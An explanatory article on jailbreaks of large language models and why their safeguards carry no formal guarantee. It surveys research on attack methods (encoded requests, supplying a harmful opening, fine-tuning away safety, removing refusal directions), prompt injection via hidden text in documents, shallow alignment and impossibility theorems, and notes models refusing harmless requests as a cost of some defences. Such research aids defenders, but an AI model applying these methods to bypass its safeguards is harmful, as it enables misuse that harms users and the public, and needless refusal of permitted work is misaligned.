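# Jailbreaks and why AI safeguards carry no formal guarantee

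## What a jailbreak is and what a guarantee would be

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an AI model to produce something its safeguards exist to prevent. The word applies mostly to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, but the models do not always refuse. Davies (2025), who works at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the institute had jailbroken every model it had tried to test. Anthropic, which makes Claude, wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks.

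That post followed a dispute over Claude Fable 5. In June 2026, three days after the model's release, the US government imposed export controls on it because of a report that researchers at Amazon had bypassed its safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it took the model offline for everyone until the government lifted the controls at the end of the month. Much of the dispute was about what sort of jailbreak the researchers had found and how much protection anyone could reasonably have expected.

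No developer of a deployed chat model offers a formal guarantee against jailbreaks. A formal guarantee is a proven statement that, for every input in a defined set, a defined failure cannot occur or occurs with at most a stated probability. The nature of a refusal helps explain why such a guarantee is so hard to provide.

### Where a refusal comes from

*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos et al., 2025) describes the usual stages of making a chat model. In pretraining, the developer trains the model on a vast body of text to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one). The resulting model can continue almost any text, including unpleasant text of the kind found on the internet, the source of much of its training material. The developer then trains it on example answers written by people, and after that on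 human preferences: people compare or score alternative answers, and training shifts the model towards the ones they prefer. The preference data rewards helpful answers, but it also rewards refusing requests that could lead to harm. This part of the process, called safety training, teaches the model to refuse.

A refusal is therefore a piece of text like any other. Safety training has made refusal the most probable continuation of certain requests, but the model has no internal list of forbidden topics to consult. The software also usually draws each token at random, according to the probabilities that the model computes, so the same request can be refused one time and answered the next. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a query produces a particular behaviour its elicitation probability. For a plainly harmful request to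 a well-trained model, the probability of a harmful answer may be tiny but not zero.

The user of a chat service sees only part of what the model receives. The model's input begins with a system prompt, in which the developer gives general instructions on how to behave. The user's messages and the model's replies follow in the same sequence of tokens, with special tokens marking where each part ends. Developers also run classifiers alongside the model. These are separate, usually smaller models that label inputs, outputs or internal activations (the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer) as allowed or harmful, and they can stop a reply. A refusal may therefore come from the model's training or from a classifier, so it matters which of these a test includes. The jailbreak evaluation in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, tests the model without the classifiers that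 surround it in production.

A guardrail is any rule, filter or trained behaviour meant to keep a model's output within policy. In defence in depth, developers layer several imperfect guardrails so that an attacker must get past all of them.

### Universal jailbreaks, narrow jailbreaks and prompt injection

*SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, puts the definition into symbols. A model is a function $M$ from prompts to responses. The attacker starts with a harmful prompt $P_{harm}$ that the model would refuse and transforms it into another prompt, $P_j$. The jailbreak succeeds if

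$$Judge(M(P_j), P_{harm}) = true,$$

where $Judge$ returns "true" when the response fulfils the malicious intent of the original prompt. The judge looks at the original because the transformed prompt may no longer resemble it. Notice how much the formula leaves to that one function. Somebody, or some other program, has to decide what counts as fulfilling a malicious intent, and the mathematics offers no help with the decision.

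Jailbreaks differ greatly in breadth. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across a wide range of prohibited requests, while a narrow one unlocks little more than one specific behaviour. Davies uses "universal jailbreak" to mean a method that reliably yields accurate, harmful help over the many exchanges a real project would take, as distinct from getting a model to say something toxic once. OpenAI reasons similarly about cyberattacks, which take dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. It concentrates on universal jailbreaks because an attacker who had to find a new jailbreak for each exchange would need much more effort.

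Anthropic also distinguishes a milder type, the minor jailbreak. Its classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless as a safety margin, and a minor jailbreak gets only requests in that margin through. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* called the Amazon finding a potential narrow jailbreak, and the company later classified all the reported jailbreaks of Fable 5 as minor. The government had judged the finding more serious when it issued the order. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, described the severity as still contested two weeks after the order.

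People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, whereas in prompt injection someone else attacks the user by hiding instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. OpenAI, however, also uses the term "direct" prompt injection for a user's attempt to override the system prompt. Both attacks are possible because the model receives everything as one stream of tokens, and nothing in its construction enforces a boundary between the instructions it should follow and the text it should only process.

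### Four grades of assurance

A promise that a jailbreak will not happen can take four forms, from weakest to strongest: a passed test set, a statistical bound for a fixed distribution of requests, a certificate for a class of changes to the input, and a proof for all inputs. The stronger forms require a precise definition of the failure, a description of what the attacker can do, and a computation that is feasible in practice.

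The weakest grade is a good score on a test set. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model of July 2026, scored a perfect 1.000 against a set of known prompt injections hidden in the output of connected tools. On a second set, with stronger attacks aimed at web search and function calls, it scored 0.910. Each score covers only the attacks in its set, and the perfect score did not predict the lower one. Red-teaming, in which authorised testers try to break a system to find its weaknesses, has the same limitation. OpenAI's automated red-teaming found a universal jailbreak that at first solved 10.0% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark despite the safeguards. After repairs, the figure for that attack fell to 0%. This figure is an attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, that yield a prohibited output, and it means little unless the reader knows what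 it is a share of. Here, the 0% covers only one attack, which the defenders had already seen. Pleasance, Lourens and Stankaitis (2025), in *Jailbreaking Large Languages (LLM) Models*, recall the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can reveal bugs in a program but can never show that there are none.

A statistical bound goes further, because it covers requests that nobody tested. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 requests drawn at random from ordinary traffic and finds no prohibited output. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of 3,000 clean results in a row is $(1-p)^{3000}$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives about 0.001, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. Medical researchers call the shortcut the rule of three, which sets the upper limit at $3/n$ after no events in $n$ trials. *Systematic reviews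 of adverse effects*, a guide to studying the side effects of treatments, warns that detecting no events does not establish that the treatment never causes them, and that researchers must ask how thorough the detection was. The same applies to model testing. If whoever grades the model's answers overlooks half of the failures, the limit doubles to 0.2%.

At ten million requests a day, a failure rate of up to 0.1% allows 10,000 failures a day. To lower that limit to one failure a day, the developer would need about thirty million random tests without a failure.

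Jones and colleagues try to close this gap by extrapolation. They found that the highest elicitation probabilities in a sample grow predictably with the number of queries, and they used this pattern to forecast rare failures at up to a thousand times the query volume they had tested. OpenAI estimates failure rates on realistic traffic more directly. It took past conversations between users and GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each, and labelled the results automatically. It estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would violate its harassment policy. Both methods address the rate of failure in use, which is the right quantity, but neither yields a guarantee.

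Recent papers turn such sampling into certificates backed by proof. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) covers guardrails that consist of a language model and a prompt telling it what to block. The method runs each of $N$ candidate prompts on a fixed set of malicious examples, counts the attacks that each one misses, and keeps only candidates whose upper limit on the miss rate falls below a chosen threshold. Because one of many candidates may look good by luck, the method divides the permitted chance of error by $N$. With twenty candidates and a 5% chance of error overall, a prompt that missed none of 3,000 examples would have an upper limit of roughly 0.2% on its miss rate, twice the limit if it were the only candidate.

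All of this holds only if conditions in deployment match those in the test. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) states that its certificate requires the model's weights, the way the software picks tokens, the system prompt and the distribution of prompts to stay the same between certification and deployment. The certified distribution may include hostile prompts, but the certificate doesn't cover an adaptive attacker, who knows or probes the defence and changes the attack in response, because that attacker deliberately changes the distribution.

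The 3,000 clean tests provide almost no assurance against an attacker of this sort. If one request in a billion gets past the safeguards, random testing will almost certainly miss it and ordinary users will seldom come across it, but someone who finds it can send it repeatedly and share it. GPT-5.6's estimated failure rates on ordinary traffic were a fraction of a percent, yet UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack tasks in every round of its testing, often within hours. UK AISI's testers had help that a real attacker would lack, including live feedback on the classifiers' labels, and the two sets of results covered different topics. Still, no one could have predicted UK AISI's results from an average over normal users.

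Computer scientists who study attacks on classifiers use "certificate" for a stricter guarantee, one that does not assume random inputs. It applies to a harmful request that a classifier correctly flags and a defined class of changes to that request, such as adding up to twenty tokens at the end. The certificate proves that the classifier will also flag every version an attacker could choose from that class. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about $10^{100}$ such endings, so the proof cannot rely on testing each one. The certificate does not cover changes outside the class, such as rewording the whole request or spreading it over several messages.

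The strongest guarantee is a proof that holds for all inputs. Software engineers have guarantees of roughly this strength for some failures. David C draws a comparison with SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command in the site's database. Parameterised queries prevent this whatever the user types, because they pass the text to the database strictly as data. This failure has an exact definition, and the database keeps commands and data separate.

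A language model offers neither advantage. First, failure is hard to define. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign. For one of them, which includes penetration testing (authorised break-ins to find weaknesses), it says that legitimate and harmful work differ in who is doing it and under what authorisation. The text of a prompt does not establish either. Misinformation is even harder to define. The word covers false or misleading content, which becomes disinformation when someone spreads it with intent to deceive, and the same paragraph can serve a propagandist or a teacher of media literacy. A deepfake is easier to define, as a synthetic image, video or audio clip that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not, but a program that checks for one needs information about who is real and what they did or said.

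The attacker's capabilities are equally hard to specify. A user can type any string the vocabulary permits, over as many messages as the service allows. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, so an attacker can also alter the model itself, after which a proof about the original no longer applies.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) considers the exact probability that a model gives a harmful response to a single prompt. With a vocabulary of size $|V|$, there are $|V|^L$ possible responses of length $L$. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a reply of only 100 tokens, that is $10^{500}$ responses, too many to enumerate, so the paper computes upper and lower bounds instead. Even the lower bound is hard to compute, because harmful responses are so rare in a safety-trained model that plain sampling usually gives zero.

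### Four views of what follows

Some researchers conclude that a determined attacker will always find a way through any set of guardrails. Anthropic and OpenAI hold that layered safeguards are enough for release if universal jailbreaks take a great deal of resources to develop and monitoring catches attackers who succeed. Supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI, a research programme that Pleasance and colleagues present as the formal counterpart to red-teaming, want developers to prove safety mathematically or build it into the system from the start. Others, including David C on prompt injection, expect the model to remain fallible and would prevent harm with controls outside the model that limit what it can do when misled.

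## Why safety training leaves gaps

Supporters of the four views disagree about the remedy but largely agree on why safety training fails. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) is the source of much of their shared account. It proposed that safety training fails in two ways, which it called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

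Competing objectives arise because developers train the same model to continue text in a likely way, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These goals are usually compatible, but they can conflict. For example, a request for a news story with false claims about a vaccine is both harmful and an ordinary writing task, and a user can word it so that refusing would break a harmless-looking instruction. Whether the model complies then depends on which goal training has made stronger for that input.

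Part of the conflict comes from the training objective. Wei and colleagues point to InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model whose training method GPT-4 built on. Its objective rewarded the answers people preferred, but it also penalised the model for moving far from its pretrained version and for getting worse at predicting ordinary text. So even safety training balances refusal against what the model learned in pretraining. The same tradeoff would apply to a larger model trained on the same objective.

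Mismatched generalisation occurs when a model can understand requests in forms that never appeared in its safety training. This happens because pretraining includes far more kinds of text than safety training does. Wei and colleagues submitted harmful requests in a common computer encoding. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not read them, and 91% of its replies were too unclear to classify. GPT-4 could read them and answered 34% of them. The more capable model was more vulnerable in this test because it had gained an ability that its safety training did not cover.

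The main experiment tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. The researchers took 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming, so safety training could have covered them. They tried about thirty ways of modifying the requests and labelled the replies by hand. GPT-4 answered 3% of the unmodified requests and Claude answered none. The best single method got GPT-4 to answer 94% of the requests, and the best one for Claude got it to answer 84%. For each of the 32 requests, at least one method worked on each model. The researchers then tried the top three methods on 317 requests that they had not looked at while designing the attacks. At least one of the three worked on 96% of these for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude.

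These figures show that the attacks worked, but not why. A control provides better evidence for the explanation. The researchers took a method that set instruction-following against refusal and reversed its instructions to remove the conflict. Its success rate on GPT-4 fell from 25% to zero. Even so, they could see only the inputs and outputs of these proprietary models, and they describe their confirmation as indirect. They also counted any on-topic answer as a success, accurate or not, so the percentages measure failures to refuse and are weak evidence of how much harm the answers could do.

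Claude v1.3 also showed the limits of fixing one weakness at a time. Anthropic had apparently trained it to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack in the test failed. But the model also refused a harmless request in the same format, and other attacks still worked. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a filter that cannot decode a message cannot flag a harmful request in it. This is a problem for developers who use small classifiers to guard large models.

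Peláez-González and colleagues add a third cause, lack of robustness. Safety training may cover a harmful topic with too few examples, so a slight change to a request makes the model answer. They consider the Berkeley account a prominent hypothesis and think researchers still do not understand well enough why safeguards fail under particular attacks.

### Shallow alignment

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), researchers at Princeton University and Google DeepMind, studied open-weight models in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They concluded that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, and called this shallow safety alignment. "Alignment" usually means training a model to behave as people intend. ICLR (2025), one of the main machine-learning conferences, named the paper one of its three outstanding papers.

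Their measurement compares an aligned chat model with its base model, the version that has had pretraining only. The researchers took 330 harmful requests and generated a harmful answer to each. They then gave both models a request $x$ and the first $k-1$ tokens of the harmful answer, written $y_{<k}$, and compared the probabilities that the two models assigned to the next token:

$$D_{KL}\big(\pi_{aligned}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{base}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big).$$

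Here $\pi$ stands for a model's probabilities, and $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For probabilities $p_i$ and $q_i$ it equals $\sum_i p_i \ln(p_i/q_i)$, which is zero when the two sets are identical. Suppose an answer can open in only two ways, refusing or complying. If the base model refuses with probability 0.3 and the aligned model refuses with probability 0.99, the divergence is about 1.14. If both models would continue a half-written harmful answer with the same probabilities, the divergence there is zero, and safety training has had no effect at that point.

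Qi and colleagues found much higher divergence at the first few tokens than later on, both for Meta's Llama-2-7B and for Google's Gemma-7B. They also found that even a base model looks safe when its answer starts with a refusal. The base version of Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers fixed the start of its answer as a short apology and refusal. For Gemma, the figure fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. People rarely write a refusal and then do what they refused to do, so a model trained only to predict text will usually continue a refusal as a refusal. Safety training can therefore work by making a refusing opening likely, while leaving the rest of the model's behaviour almost unchanged.

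The usual training methods do little to teach a model to refuse once it has begun a harmful answer. The example answers people write don't start with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. When training rewards or penalises the model's own answers, nearly all its answers to harmful requests soon begin with a refusal, which leaves few harmful beginnings to penalise.

Suppose, for illustration, that training makes a model open with a refusal 99% of the time, and that it always refuses after such an opening. If it opens with compliance instead, it later refuses only 5% of the time. The probability of harmful output is then $0.01 \times 0.95$, or about 1%, on an ordinary request, but 95% once the opening is compliant.

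A developer who saw only the 1% rate of harmful output on ordinary requests might train the model harder to begin with a refusal. Raising the probability of such an opening to 99.9% would cut that rate tenfold, to about 0.1%, but the rate after a compliant opening would stay at 95%. If the developer instead raised the chance of refusing after a compliant opening from 5% to 95%, harmful output would fall to 0.05% on ordinary requests and to 5% after a compliant opening. A test that uses only ordinary requests would hardly distinguish these two models.

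The real models behaved much like the invented one. The aligned Llama-2 gave no harmful answers to the plain requests. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases, and with forty tokens it did so in 57.0%. Providers of closed models can stop users from writing the start of the model's answer, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can write it themselves. Many other attacks work by making the model more likely to start its answer by complying.

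As a remedy, Qi and colleagues trained the model to refuse even after it had begun a harmful answer. They built 256 examples, each with a harmful request, part of a harmful answer and then a refusal. In half of the training cases they left out the partial answer, and in the rest it was one to 100 tokens long. They mixed in harmless requests with the model's original answers to keep it useful. The table shows the share of the 330 harmful requests on which each type of attack succeeded.

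| Attack | Original Llama-2 chat model | After recovery training |
|---|---:|---:|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Computer-optimised text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Repeated sampling under varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The new training made the model only slightly less useful. Its score on AlpacaEval, a test of how well it follows instructions, fell from 51.8 to 49.5, while scores on most other tests barely changed. The training helped most against the weakness that the new examples directly addressed. Optimised text still worked on nearly a fifth of the requests, and the researchers warn that attackers who adapt to the new training may defeat it.

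Further training could still weaken the model's safeguards. Six small updates on harmful examples had raised the original model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, with the largest changes again in the first few tokens. Recovery training did little against such deliberate attacks. A separate method, which penalised changes to the first five tokens during further training, kept the rate at 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. But this works only if whoever does the training applies the penalty. A company can require it when customers train models on its servers, while someone who has downloaded the parameters can leave it out.

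Later work has extended the effect of safety training further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained three models in stages and measured how strongly they suppressed each token of an unsafe answer. Average suppression at positions 20 to 100 was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for a standard method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The models also better resisted attacks that supply a harmful opening. Shallowness therefore seems to come largely from how developers have trained their models, and they can reduce it.

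### How models represent refusal

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, which researchers can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Some concepts correspond to directions in this space. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, traces how the understanding of refusal has changed. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found a single direction that controlled refusal. When they removed it, the models stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones. In 2025, Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that could each control refusal, which showed that the single-direction account was too simple.

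Recognising harm and refusing are also partly separate processes. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) compared a model's internal states at two places in the input. At the end of the user's instruction, the states cluster by whether the request is harmful. At the special tokens that follow, which mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's, they cluster by whether the model will refuse. When the researchers left out those tokens, the refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 96.0% to 58.9% for one Llama 3 model and by about 15 to 17 percentage points for two others. In a task designed to tell harmfulness and refusal apart, pushing the internal states along the harmfulness direction had the opposite effect on the reply to pushing them along the refusal direction. This is causal evidence for two mechanisms, whereas the clusters show only a correlation.

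A jailbreak can suppress refusal while the model's internal state still marks the request as harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found a similar signal partway through harmful answers. Its method takes a partly written answer, inserts the tokens that normally open the model's turn, and examines the model's internal state at those tokens. This state revealed the harm more clearly as the harmful answer grew longer, while the state at the last ordinary token was far less informative.

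These results are fairly encouraging for defenders. In many failures, the network has computed the information needed to refuse, but training has not reliably connected it to the output. A classifier that reads internal activations may be able to use that information even when the model answers.

### Refusal-escape directions

Could training ever make the connection perfect? Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, analysed this mathematically in May 2026. They start from an ideal model whose choice between answering and refusing depends only on whether the request has a harmful meaning. No change that preserved the harmful meaning could move such a model towards answering. A refusal-escape direction is a small change to the input that does exactly this. They define it as

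$$R_Y(X) = P_{U(X)^{\perp}}\big(J(X)^{*}Y\big).$$

$X$ is the prompt in numerical form, and $Y$ is a direction in the network's final internal state that separates answering from refusing. $J(X)^{*}Y$ traces $Y$ back through the network to find the change in the input that moves that state most towards answering. $U(X)$ contains the changes that would alter the model's classification of the request as harmful. The projection $P$ removes these changes, leaving the refusal-escape direction.

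A toy model with two inputs shows how phrasing can affect refusal. Let $m$ be how harmful a request is, let $s$ be some feature of its phrasing, and let the model's tendency to answer be $-3m + 2s$. This tendency increases fastest in the direction $(-3, 2)$, which makes the request less harmful and changes its phrasing. Holding harmfulness fixed leaves $(0, 2)$, so a change in phrasing alone can still move the model towards answering. Refusal would depend only on meaning if the coefficient of $s$ were zero.

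Chen and colleagues prove that the direction is exactly the sum of contributions from five sources in the network. The first four are the attention layers, which mix information between tokens; the feed-forward layers, which transform the numbers for each token; the normalisation steps, which rescale those numbers; and the residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The fifth, the terminal source, is the part of the final answer-or-refuse direction that the harmful meaning of the request does not account for.

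Except under special conditions, the contributions from normalisation, residual connections and the terminal source are each non-zero almost everywhere in the region the theorem covers. To remove their effect, the attention and feed-forward layers would have to create those conditions, cancel the contributions or block their path, while also producing good answers to harmless requests.

According to the theorem, these two jobs can conflict. Its proof treats the network's operations as analytic functions. These are very smooth functions, and if two of them agree throughout one small region, they agree throughout the whole connected region on which they are defined. So if the layers do exactly what cancellation requires for inputs near harmful requests, that also fixes what they do near harmless ones. If good answers to the harmless requests require anything different, no setting of the model's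 parameters can meet both requirements exactly.

The conclusion depends heavily on that "if". The researchers think the two demands will generally differ, but they acknowledge that they have not proved this for every real model. They also acknowledge that a practical defence might only need to weaken refusal-escape directions, not eliminate them. In addition, the theorem allows continuous changes to the numbers that represent a prompt, while a chat user can only send tokens, which are isolated points in that space. A model could therefore have an escape direction that no available sequence of tokens can follow far enough to matter.

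Their experiments covered five open-weight models and five published attack methods, with 100 pairs of prompts for each combination. Each pair had a harmful request that the model refused and a jailbreak version that it answered. The researchers moved gradually from the first to the second in the numerical input space, checking the output along the way. Many attacks succeeded within the first 5% of the path. Refusal-escape directions accounted for most of the local shift towards answering, and the terminal source contributed most consistently of the five.

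This evidence is weaker than the proof of the decomposition. The researchers defined the answering direction for each pair from that pair's own successful jailbreak, and they approximated sensitivity to harmful meaning by a single direction. Removing one direction from a space with many thousands usually leaves most of any change intact, so it is not very surprising that the remainder explained most of the shift. They recommend making comparisons with failed attacks and harmless rewording, and testing whether suppressing these directions makes jailbreaks less successful. Until someone does that work, refusal-escape directions describe a weakness precisely, but there is limited evidence that they cause it.

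### Training models to reason about policy

Many newer models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and developers have tried to use this for safety. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) describes the best-known method, deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues introduced. A strong reasoning model receives a request together with the relevant safety policy and writes out its reasoning and an answer. Another model scores the results and discards the poor ones. Developers then remove the policy from the examples and train a model to produce the reasoning and answer from the request alone. They often finish with reinforcement learning, which gives the model higher rewards for better answers.

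This should help for two reasons. A policy can cover requests that look nothing like the training examples, which should reduce mismatched generalisation. The model also reasons before it answers, so its decision no longer has to depend on the answer's first few tokens.

Test scores have improved. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) rewards models for sound safety reasoning. With this training, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small open-weight reasoning model, resisted 100% of attacks on the WildJailbreak test, up from 84%. Standard tests have become so easy for current reasoning models that researchers need harder ones to compare them.

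Pathmanathan and Huang found that older behaviour can survive safety training. They trained six student models on reasoning written by seven teacher models, for 42 combinations, and drew eight answers to each harmful request. In a significant fraction of the cases where a single answer had been unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe, so the outcome depended heavily on chance. By the same divergence measure that Qi and colleagues used, the unsafe answers were also closer than the safe ones to what the student model would have produced before safety training. Picking the answer whose internal state differed most from that of the earlier model reduced attack success rates by 28% to 35% on average across three tests, and it still helped after reinforcement learning. However, the students were small models trained on other models' reasoning, and a large model trained on its own reasoning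 might retain less of its earlier behaviour.

More fundamentally, the written reasoning may not determine whether a model refuses. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied four open-weight reasoning models. For each model, they trained a simple classifier to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal, using only the model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning. The classifiers were right 76% to 88% of the time, with refusals and answers weighted equally. The first word itself predicted almost nothing, so the information was in the internal state.

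The researchers note that an early prediction is not a fault if the request is obvious, so they tested whether later reasoning could change the outcome. They cut the reasoning off after its first 20%, generated eight final answers from that point and calculated $4q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of refusals. The value is 1 when the answers split evenly and 0 when they all agree. The average was below 0.2 for every model. A 95-to-5 split would give 0.19, so the outcome was mostly settled after a fifth of the reasoning. The text after that point often appeared to switch between reasons for and against, but about 74% of these apparent changes of mind came when the answer was already almost certain.

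Turning reasoning on also did not reduce both kinds of error at once. Between 70% and 97% of requests got the same outcome with and without it. With reasoning, three of the models tended to answer more often, including when they should have refused, while the fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, tended to refuse more often, including when the request was harmless. The defences Ri and colleagues tested mostly either had little effect or reduced harmful answers but increased refusals of harmless requests. A low attack success rate can therefore be misleading unless the developer also reports how often the model refuses harmless requests.

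Reasoning-based training has made models more resistant to known attacks, but it has not removed the causes that Wei and colleagues described. The largest model in the Princeton study had about 20 billion parameters, and the leading commercial models may make better use of their reasoning. Still, a developer cannot treat careful-looking reasoning as evidence that the model decided carefully.

### A fault of today's training, or of any such system

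Shallow alignment seems to be a flaw in training. Developers had not shown models how to recover after starting a harmful answer, and training on 256 examples of such recovery made a large difference. Better training could also help because models often detect harm internally but fail to act on it.

Failures caused by competing objectives are harder to blame on poorly chosen training examples. A model that can help a company test its own defences has much of the knowledge needed to attack someone else's, so a developer who wants to offer that help has to decide which requests the model should refuse, and users will try to talk it into answering them anyway. Wei and colleagues suggested that a full solution might mean abandoning the present sequence of pretraining followed by safety training, for instance by including human values from the start of pretraining. Some researchers want different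 architectures, and others claim to have proved that no set of guardrails can be complete, however the model is trained.

The experiments do not show which of these positions is correct. A jailbreak of one model shows that its training was inadequate, but does not show whether an untried method would work. The theorem on refusal-escape directions comes closer to a general limit, but it rules out only their exact elimination, and only in models that meet a condition that the paper does not show to hold for all models.

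## The view that no set of guardrails can be complete

Several researchers claim to have proved that some jailbreak always exists, whatever the developer does. If they are right, fixes can make jailbreaks rarer or more difficult but can never eliminate them. But the proofs rest on quite different assumptions, and some establish less than the papers' titles suggest.

### Vassilev's theorem

Apostol Vassilev (2025), a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the most general claim, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. His paper, *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026. He assumes only that AI systems compute, so he expects the result to hold for every architecture, present or future.

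He starts with an organisation whose policy divides all possible prompts into permitted and forbidden ones. He then treats all its guardrails, from the cleaning of training data to the monitoring of outputs, as a single checker $C$. The checker receives a statement $T$ and a proposed proof $p$, and $C(T,p)=1$ exactly when $T$ is true and the checker can verify that $p$ proves it. According to the theorem, for every checker there is a truth $T$ concerning forbidden prompts such that

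$$C(T,p) \neq 1 \quad \text{for every } p.$$

The idea goes back to Kurt Gödel, who proved in 1931 that any consistent system of rules that is rich enough for arithmetic, and whose proofs a machine could check, leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev uses a later form of this theorem, published by Gregory Chaitin in 1974, about the length of computer programs. A very short program can print a million zeros, but most long strings have no program much shorter than themselves, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Chaitin showed that, beyond a certain length, no such system can prove that any particular string lacks a much shorter program.

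Vassilev first proves that there are infinitely many forbidden prompts. If there were a longest one, somebody could add harmless words to it and get a longer one that was still forbidden. For any number $n$, there are only finitely many programs of $n$ bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt, so infinitely many forbidden prompts have no program that short. If the checker could verify this for even one of them, somebody could write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs in order of length and prints the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof.

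Suppose the checker and the search routine together take up 10,000 bits, and $n$ is 20,000. Writing down $n$ takes another 15 bits, so the whole program is 10,015 bits long. If the checker accepted a proof that some forbidden prompt has no program of 20,000 bits or fewer, this program would print that prompt, which is a contradiction. The checker therefore never accepts such a proof, although infinitely many forbidden prompts have no program that short.

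Vassilev concludes from this that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. This seems to be the weak step. The checker cannot prove a certain truth about the length of the programs that print a prompt, but a guardrail only has to recognise that the prompt is forbidden. For example, a policy might forbid every prompt containing the word "casino". There are infinitely many such prompts, and the theorem holds for this policy too, yet a one-line program blocks them all. So the theorem cannot by itself imply that guardrails fail.

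Real models also have a context window, a limit on how much text they can take in at once, which makes the number of possible prompts finite. Vassilev gives a second theorem for this case, with nearly the same proof, assuming that the guardrails are far fewer than the possible adversarial prompts. To produce the contradiction, $n$ must be larger than the length of the guardrail program. With a finite window, $n$ must also be smaller than the amount of information in the longest prompts, or the statement will not be true of any prompt. A window of a million tokens, at about four characters each, holds around 32 million bits. A written list of rules could be far shorter than that. A learned classifier with 12 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, takes up 192 billion bits, about 6,000 times as much as the longest prompt. Unless that classifier can be compressed enormously, no value of $n$ meets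 both conditions, and the proof does not apply to it.

Rice's theorem, used in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), is closer to the problem that guardrails face. Under this theorem, no program can decide, for all programs, any non-trivial property of what they compute. A hypothetical ideal model would run any program a user described, for as long as the program took, and report the result. Whether the model ever produced something forbidden could then depend on whether some program ever finished, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can decide this. No filter for such a model could block every prompt that leads to forbidden output and let every other prompt through. A filter could still block every prompt it was unable to clear, but it would then refuse many harmless requests.

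The same preprint argues that the obstacle returns when a system modifies itself and when a more capable supervisor does the checking, because somebody then has to verify the supervisor. For finite hardware, it relies on Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which rules out any algorithm that decides, for every logical formula, whether some finite structure satisfies it. The theorem covers finite structures of all sizes, but a particular deployed model has one size and stops after a limited number of tokens, so in principle a filter can find out what the model would answer by running it. In practice, that takes as much computation as the model itself, and developers want filters that use much less.

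### Filters weaker than the model they guard

*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, ICLR 2026) bases a theorem on this difference in computation. One of the researchers, Shafi Goldwasser, received a Turing Award for her work in cryptography. The theorem concerns a filter that reads each prompt and either rejects it or passes it to the model. The filter's developer may query the model as often as they like during training, but in use the filter cannot see the model's parameters and runs significantly faster than the model. The researchers think this matches current practice. Llama Guard 4, Meta's largest and newest filter when they wrote, has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models.

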